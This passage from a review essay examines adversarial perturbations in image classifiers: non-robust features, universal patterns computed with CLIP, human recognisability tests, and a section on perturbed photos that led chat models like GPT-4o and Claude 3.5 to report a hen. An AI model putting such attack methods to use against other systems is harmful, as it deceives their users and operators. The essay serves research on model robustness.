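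Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when its data contain no fragile features. He used pictures that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture.

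Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial perturbations, not all, come from useful features, so fixing bugs will not remove the problem. They also thought the experiment supported their view, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were also useless for training. When they added Nakkiran's result to their plot of transfer against learning, it fit the existing trend.

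Their reply is weaker where it argues that networks trained with fixed targets learn more from the non-robust features than from the visible shapes. This was true in their own experiment and in Nakkiran's with the ℓ2 limit, but with the ℓ∞ limit, the network trained on PGD perturbations gave the shifted label more often than the right one.

The two sides agree on the main point, that a perturbation's content depends on how one searches for it. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others. One can also search for perturbations that fool as many networks as possible.

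### Universal perturbations computed from a class name

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* computes targeted universal perturbations with CLIP, the model that matches pictures with descriptions. The method needs the name of the target class, the names of the other classes and a collection of unrelated photographs. It looks for a single pattern that shifts CLIP's representation of any photograph towards the target's name and away from the other names. During the search, it repeatedly moves, rotates and partly covers the pictures so that the pattern can't depend on exact positions.

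The search doesn't use the networks under attack or their training photographs. For the ImageNet tests, the researchers also stripped the photograph collection of every class that the attacked networks recognise. The table shows how often ImageNet networks labelled perturbed photographs "hen". The last column is for CleanSheet, an earlier universal method that doesn't use CLIP. It trains several convolutional networks on the attacked network's training data and looks for a pattern that works on all of them.

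| Networks attacked | CLIP, up to 16/255 | CLIP, up to 32/255 | CleanSheet, up to 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 35.0% | 77.2% | 63.0% |
| VGG | 30.6% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| MobileNet | 49.4% | 85.1% | 65.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 32.9% | 75.4% | 52.4% |
| DenseNet | 38.1% | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 14.1% | 63.4% | 24.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 12.7% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Average | 30.4% | 69.7% | 52.9% |

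On clean photographs, the rate was about 0.2%. The results were higher on datasets with fewer classes. At 32/255, the average was 96.5% on CIFAR-10 with "ship" as the target and 94.5% on CIFAR-100 with "bicycle".

These results differ greatly from the near-zero transfer of the "sea lion" perturbations, but those changed each colour value by at most 10/255. Size matters, since halving the limit from 32/255 to 16/255 cut the average on ImageNet by more than half. Even at 16/255, though, the "hen" pattern reached its target on every family of networks, including transformers.

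The study also reports how often "hen" was among a network's five highest classes. For Swin at 16/255, "hen" was in the top five on 95.9% of photographs but came first on only 12.7%. The top-five figure may overstate how often the pattern adds evidence for hens, because a competing attack that put "hen" first on only 1.6% of photographs still got it into Swin's top five on 51.8%. Swin may rank "hen" highly for many kinds of disturbed pictures. Testing random patterns of the same size would show whether it does.

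### Is CLIP the reason?

CLIP learned from about two billion captioned pictures, not from ImageNet's labels. A "hen" pattern that works on both CLIP and an ImageNet classifier can't depend on the quirks of a single network or dataset. The pattern may reflect something close to a concept of a hen that both networks learned.

The study's comparisons suggest that this is only part of the answer. Without the random changes to the pictures, the success rate at 32/255 fell to between 0.4% and 12% on four families of ImageNet networks. Without the names of the other classes, it was 14% to 25%. Three other attack methods averaged only 9% to 28% when adapted to use CLIP, so using CLIP is evidently not enough to make a pattern transfer.

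CLIP isn't necessary either. CleanSheet averaged 52.9% without it, and its pattern worked on about a quarter of photographs on the transformers, even though it was computed only on convolutional networks. Both CleanSheet and the CLIP method force the pattern to work under varied conditions. Computing a pattern on several networks removes what only one of them responds to, much as computing it on many photographs removes what depends on a single picture.

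When the researchers replaced CLIP with two other models that link pictures to text, the average was 51.5% with SigLIP and 65.0% with ImageBind. So the method doesn't depend on CLIP specifically, but all three models learned from pictures paired with text. The experiment lacks a control that uses an ordinary ImageNet classifier in CLIP's place and keeps the rest of the method unchanged. If that classifier's patterns transferred as well, learning from captions would not explain the transfer.

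The target can also be a set of example pictures instead of a word. With 16 pictures per class, this worked about as well as using the class name. For celebrity faces, even one picture per person worked better than the name, and four per person brought the success rate above 90%. The pattern can therefore contain only what CLIP associates with its target, which is apparently very little for many people's names.

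Patterns for some classes succeeded much less often than others. At 32/255, "Labrador retriever" averaged 23.0% on ImageNet, while "jeans", "sombrero" and "amphibious vehicle" all exceeded 64%. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so a pattern with general dog features could easily make a network predict the wrong breed. On CIFAR-100, the "road" pattern succeeded on 93.1% of photographs with ViT networks but only 14.6% with ResNets. The study suggests that networks recognise some classes by robust features, such as colours, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. The ViT networks were also pretrained on other images, which may have made their features more like CLIP's.

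The patterns had little effect on robust networks. Eight robust networks trained on ImageNet labeled only 6% to 12% of photographs "hen" at 32/255. Ordinary networks therefore share whatever the patterns contain much more than robust ones do, as one would expect of non-robust features.

Training new networks on the perturbations would be a more direct test. If the CLIP patterns contain features of real hens and ships, a network trained on them should recognise ordinary photographs of these classes better than one trained on Park and colleagues' universal perturbations.

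### Transfer to chat models

Multimodal chat models allow a different kind of test because they can describe a picture in their own words. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* added the "hen" pattern to 100 photographs at 16/255 and asked three of these models, all since superseded, to classify the images.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| A hen and the real subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
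| The real subject with a hen as an unnatural layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the real subject | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The study counts the first two rows as successful attacks, which gives 80%, 64% and 54%. The third row is a failure for an attacker, but it is still evidence of class content because the model identified a hen. Including it gives rates of 80%, 74% and 78%, so GPT-4o detected the hen about as often as Claude 3.5 did but was better at telling that the hen did not belong to the scene. These results also raise the possibility that the models recognised something a person could see.

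Four competing attacks, three of them image-specific, succeeded on at most 11% of the photographs with any of these models. Image-specific perturbations therefore don't always transfer better than universal ones. Park and colleagues compared perturbations computed in the same way on the same network, but here the methods and networks used to compute them also differed.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a picture as the target instead of a class name. They compute one pattern per target using several image encoders from models like CLIP, also with pixel changes of up to 16/255. The attack succeeds if a chat model describes a perturbed photograph much as it describes the target picture. On photographs not used to compute the pattern, their success rate was 23.7 percentage points higher than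 the best earlier universal method's on GPT-4o and 19.9 points higher on Gemini 2.0.

One of their findings suggests that part of a targeted pattern is not specific to its target. They computed a general starting pattern from many targets, then adapted it to each new one. Adapting it for 50 steps worked about as well as 300 steps from scratch, and sometimes better. The general pattern can't contain the features of a target it was never computed for. It may instead weaken the photograph's own features, which would help with any target.

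Universal perturbations also transfer better when they are computed with more models. Huang and colleagues used collections of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP encoders, and transfer to other CLIP encoders, and to chat models that use them, improved as the collection grew. At each step they prioritised the encoders that the perturbation fooled least, so it couldn't rely on the weaknesses of a few. However, their main results are for untargeted perturbations, and the most common label these produced varied between datasets, from "ship" on one to "ray" on another. The results therefore show that many encoders share a weakness, but not that the weakness is specific to any one class.

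## Is the class content really unrecognisable to people?

Chat models found a hen in photographs that had only a faint "hen" pattern added to them, so perhaps a person could too. Many researchers have assumed otherwise and call adversarial perturbations non-semantic, a description that fits some perturbations much better than others.

### Textures and noise

Jetley and colleagues found evidence that people can't recognise the class content. They used the curvature of the decision boundary to link patterns to single classes. Diamond-shaped stripes make a network predict "frog", but nothing about them suggests a frog to a person. The patterns for other classes were similarly unrecognisable, and the researchers describe them as "devoid of a clear semantic link" to those classes. They conclude that networks use a simpler notion of class than people commonly assume.

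But any single direction is hard to recognise. A photograph is a sum of thousands of wave patterns, and none of them looks like anything by itself. Jetley and colleagues also projected CIFAR-100 images onto whole sets of directions. Attacks confined to the same directions needed only small changes when a person could still recognise the object in the projected image, and large changes when nothing was recognisable. The directions a network relies on therefore seem to contain much of what people use to recognise objects, even if each one looks meaningless.

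Image-specific perturbations look like noise even when magnified. Park and colleagues computed two for the same photograph, one aimed at "bird" and one at "feline", and could not identify either class in them.

### Bird heads and car outlines

Universal perturbations, however, can contain recognisable shapes. When Park and colleagues computed one for each of their ten broad ImageNet classes and magnified it, they saw dog and cat heads, birds, outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms. Patterns aimed at particular kinds of bird included the outline of a chicken and the neck of an ostrich. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) had already studied networks that label every part of a picture, and reported that perturbations that made such a network output one fixed scene had local structures resembling that scene.

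To display a perturbation, Park and colleagues cut off its most extreme values and stretched the rest over the full range of brightness. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture and their ℓ2 limit of 6, this multiplies the contrast by about 11. They treated both kinds of perturbation the same way, so the added contrast can't explain why only the universal ones showed birds. But a viewer who sees the bird in the enhanced picture might not see it in a perturbed photograph.

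For a network trained on all of ImageNet, Park and colleagues hand-picked the classes with the clearest patterns, so we can't infer from those pictures how many of the 1,000 classes have a clear pattern. The pictures for the ten broad classes are better evidence because they include all ten. Similar shapes appeared with a VGG11 network and under an ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, the computation sometimes failed for "bird" and "cat", and the resulting patterns had no recognisable content.

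The shapes emerge as one perturbation has to work on more photographs. For "bird", they became obvious only at about 64 photographs or more. New networks trained on such perturbations lose accuracy much sooner, and their accuracy is already low at 16 photographs. Between 16 and 64, the perturbations are neither easy to recognise nor very useful for training.

One plausible reason for the shapes is that a universal perturbation can't depend on faint signs of a bird already in a photograph, so it has to add a head or a wing itself. Park and colleagues got similar but fainter shapes even when they used many altered copies of a single photograph.

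### Do the recognisable parts move the network?

A bird head could be visible in a perturbation without having much to do with its effect. Park and colleagues tested this with patches:

1. Cut 64 patches of 80 by 80 pixels from random places in a universal perturbation. Each covers about an eighth of a 224 by 224 picture.
2. For perturbations with an ℓ2 limit, scale all the patches to the same norm, so that none succeeds just because it is stronger.
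3. Add each patch on its own to test photographs and count how often the network predicts the target class.
4. Compare how the most and least effective patches look.

The most effective patches were also the easiest to recognise as the target class. This is good evidence that the recognisable parts affect the network, but the researchers judged the patches by eye and knew the target. They show the three best and two worst patches for each class and don't measure how recognisable all 64 are. Asking people who didn't know the target to rate the patches would make the test much stronger.

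The unrecognisable parts of a perturbation also contribute to its effect. Park and colleagues found that perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit became less effective when they either blanked out the weakest patches or replaced them with copies of the strongest. The weak patches evidently help in combination with the rest, even though they do little alone.

Park and colleagues found that a robust network responded to none of the patches they tried, however much they amplified them, while ordinary networks responded most to the recognisable ones. They infer that some non-robust features are recognisable to people, such as a faint bird head. I find this plausible, but researchers generally consider robust networks closer to human vision, so a pattern that really looks like a bird should have some effect on one. Perhaps the robust network needs colours or a whole body, or perhaps the heads are less birdlike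 than they seem to someone looking for a bird.

### Moving the pattern sideways

People recognise a bird wherever it appears in a picture, so Park and colleagues tested whether perturbations still work after being moved. They shifted image-specific perturbations for 256 photographs in steps of four pixels, and anything pushed off one edge reappeared at the opposite one. They did the same with ten universal perturbations.

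At shifts of more than eight pixels, the image-specific perturbations produced the target class 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. The universal perturbations became less effective but stayed above chance. Park and colleagues count this as a second way universal perturbations resemble human vision.

Their own explanation makes the result less telling. Let v be a universal perturbation, x a photograph and T a sideways shift. Because v works on most photographs, it should also work on the shifted photograph T(x). Most networks give a picture nearly the same label after a small shift, so we can move the whole perturbed picture back:

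T(x) + v → x + T⁻¹(v).

The right-hand side is the original photograph with a shifted perturbation, which should therefore work too. This argument doesn't require v to look like a bird, so a universal pattern of meaningless stripes should also pass the test. The shift test shows that image-specific perturbations depend on lining up with their photograph, but it is weak evidence about what people can recognise.

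### Averages of 2,700 perturbations

Image-specific perturbations may also contain recognisable shapes that noise hides. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* averaged perturbations from 270 networks, on the reasoning that each network's perturbation contains different noise and only fragments of the object. Averaging should therefore cancel the noise and assemble the fragments. Each average combined 2,700 perturbations, using ten noisy copies of the photograph for each network.

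In a recognition test, the 200 reversed and rescaled averages were divided into four sets of 50, and twelve people per set chose from 20 labels. With the highest and lowest scores in each set dropped, the average accuracy was 80.7%, against 5% for guessing. VGG16's accuracy on the same averages was 56%. The test covered only one attack method, and people never saw perturbations from a single network, so we don't know how much averaging helped them.

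The right answer in this test was the class of the original photograph. The average perturbation for a shark looks like the negative of a shark, an effect the researchers call masking. People can evidently recognise the class that such a perturbation removes, which is different from recognising the class the network then predicts.

The evidence for new class features, which the researchers call generation, is weaker. For photographs, it comes mainly from closely related classes, such as the hen that acquires a cock's redder crest. The researchers also displayed these perturbations on top of the photographs, so the viewer already sees a hen. Handwritten digits gave clearer evidence. Averaged perturbations for a "1" contained a blurred "4" with one attack and a clear "7" with another.

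The masking shapes don't depend on the details of one attack. They appeared, less distinctly, without the noisy copies, and also with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of following gradients. Within the outline of the object, averages from different gradient attacks had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.13 to 0.31 for perturbations from a single network.

To test whether these shapes fool networks, the researchers used a dataset in which people had marked each object's pixels. They kept only the part of the average inside the object or only the part outside it, and set every remaining change to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average accuracy of four networks, with ranges covering three attacks.

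| Perturbed area | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8% |
| Background only | 60.6–69.0% |
| Object only | 32.2–37.0% |
| Whole picture | 13.2–19.7% |

The objects covered only about 45% of the picture on average, so area can't explain the difference. Without the noisy copies, raising the changes to 0.1 lowered accuracy to as little as 11.3% for the objects, but never below 61.4% for the backgrounds.

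The researchers conclude that recognisable features are critical to the attack. But they counted everything inside the object's outline as recognisable, including any noise. The object also contains most of the evidence for the right class, so almost any well-aimed change there should do more harm than a change to the background. It would be better to compare two perturbations confined to the same object, only one of which people can recognise.

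Some indirect evidence comes from how well perturbations transfer between networks. Perturbations from a single ResNet-50 left three other networks with 63% to 77% accuracy, far more than the recognisable averaged perturbations did. However, averaging also removes whatever affects only one network, so the averaged perturbations would probably transfer better even if they showed nothing recognisable.

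### A dog's nose without the dog

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests how a perturbation can look meaningless and still come from a meaningful feature. A network might identify dogs partly by the texture of their noses. A small perturbation can add that texture anywhere, where it looks like noise, but in real photographs the texture appears with the rest of the dog. Springer and colleagues call such a non-robust feature entangled with the robust features of the whole animal. The alternative is that networks rely on accidental regularities in the dataset that are unrelated to a dog's visible parts.

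They tested this by training a network on one kind of feature and testing it on the other:

1. Train a network on perturbed photographs labelled with their target classes, as Ilyas and colleagues did, so that it learns mainly non-robust features.
2. Take a robust network and a photograph of, say, a dog.
3. Start from a different, randomly chosen picture, and change it until the robust network's last internal layer responds much as it does to the dog.
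4. Label the result "dog". On average, only features that the robust network uses should now help to predict this label.
5. Test the first network on many such pictures.

If the non-robust features were unrelated to the robust ones, the first network should do no better than guessing. The ranges in the table cover robust networks trained to resist four different sizes of perturbation. ImageNet-9 is a set of small pictures of nine kinds of animal.

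| Dataset | Targets in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on robust-feature pictures | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | fixed | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 | random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | fixed | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

Robust feature leakage could explain some of the results for random targets, but not those for fixed targets. With fixed targets on ImageNet-9, the network's accuracy was about twice chance, which is fairly good evidence of entanglement. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was barely above chance, so the evidence there is much weaker.

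Springer and colleagues also found that targeted perturbations computed on a slightly robust network worked far better on other networks than those computed on an ordinary one. This fits their view that networks share robust features more widely than non-robust ones. However, they did not test people, and their link to human vision rests on earlier findings that robust features are easier to interpret. A feature entangled with a dog's nose may still be unrecognisable when it appears alone.

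### Using a perturbation to draw a class

Some researchers use perturbations to find out what a network has learned about a class. The method in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* looks for one pattern that makes a network assign at least 80% of 256 photographs to a target class that none of them shows. It then refines the pattern repeatedly. Each time, it passes the pattern through the network's convolutional layers, finds the regions that cause the most activity, multiplies those by five, erases the rest and continues the search from the result.

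With an ordinary VGG-16, the method produced shapes that people can associate with the target, such as nails for "nail". Since the method uses no photographs of the target class, the shapes must come from the network. Other networks also classified the patterns as the intended class with high confidence. The paper argues that ordinary networks therefore differ less from human perception than adversarial perturbations suggest.

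This is weaker evidence about perturbations in general because the refinement erases the quiet regions and amplifies the active ones to make the picture cleaner. The paper also shows selected examples next to their labels. In another experiment, the researchers removed the size limit and continued until a pattern fooled VGG-16 every time, by which point it contained repeated features of the target class. Both experiments show that an ordinary network contains enough information to draw something recognisable, but a typical small perturbation may contain much less of it.

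### Guessing the label without being told

A bird is much easier to see in a tangle of curves once you know the network labelled it a bird, so people need to be tested without being told the label. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given to adversarial images. Most of their experiments used fooling images, which contain no photograph. When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the same set of images, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to a network's mistakes.

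Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. When people chose from 48 labels, their average agreement with the network was only 10%, against 2% for guessing, although about 90% of them agreed with it more often than chance. None of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half of the images. For slightly altered handwritten digits, average agreement was 16%, against 11% for guessing.

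People's agreement with the network depended heavily on the labels they were offered. One image showed a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since these can also look like a glowing orange curve. With such competing labels for ten images, agreement was 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, it was 49.8%. The choice of image mattered just as much. For the same ten classes, agreement was well above chance with the most recognisable images and below chance with the least recognisable ones.

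Magnified universal perturbations need the same kind of test. People would have to see all the patterns, not just the clearest, and choose between "bird" and other things with curved outlines. Park and colleagues' results suggest that people would recognise the class in some patterns, but their examples can't show how many.

### Looking at perturbations at their real size

People can also respond to a perturbation that hasn't been magnified, even when they can't name what it shows. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. Each version had an image-specific perturbation, one aimed at "cat", for example, and the other at "truck". The participants had to choose which version looked more like a cat, even if the photograph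 showed neither a cat nor a truck.

When each colour value could change by at most 2 of the 255 steps, people chose the version aimed at the named class 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The human preference grew with larger perturbations, of up to 16 steps, and averaged about 6 percentage points above chance across all sizes. In some blocks of trials, the researchers asked which version looked more like a truck, and people's answers to the same pairs changed accordingly, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

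The effect is far too small for anyone to mistake the photograph for a cat, and in a separate test people still usually classified the perturbed photographs correctly. But the effect shows that even image-specific perturbations can contain a trace of the target class that people respond to. The researchers computed these perturbations on several networks at once, which may have made the trace stronger than using one network would have.

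More recent tests measure somewhat different things. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) measured how often people notice a perturbation. People did poorly with small perturbations but much better at 8/255. Noticing an alteration is much easier than naming the class it favours. The chat models in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* named the class, but their vision may share weaknesses with CLIP that people don't have.

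Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse case, in which a large, visible perturbation hides an object from people while the network still classifies it correctly. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network stayed at 100% accuracy, while a separate recognition model, which stood in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. Five people in a pilot test also did worse than the network. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a network can still use class evidence after the shapes people rely on have largely disappeared.
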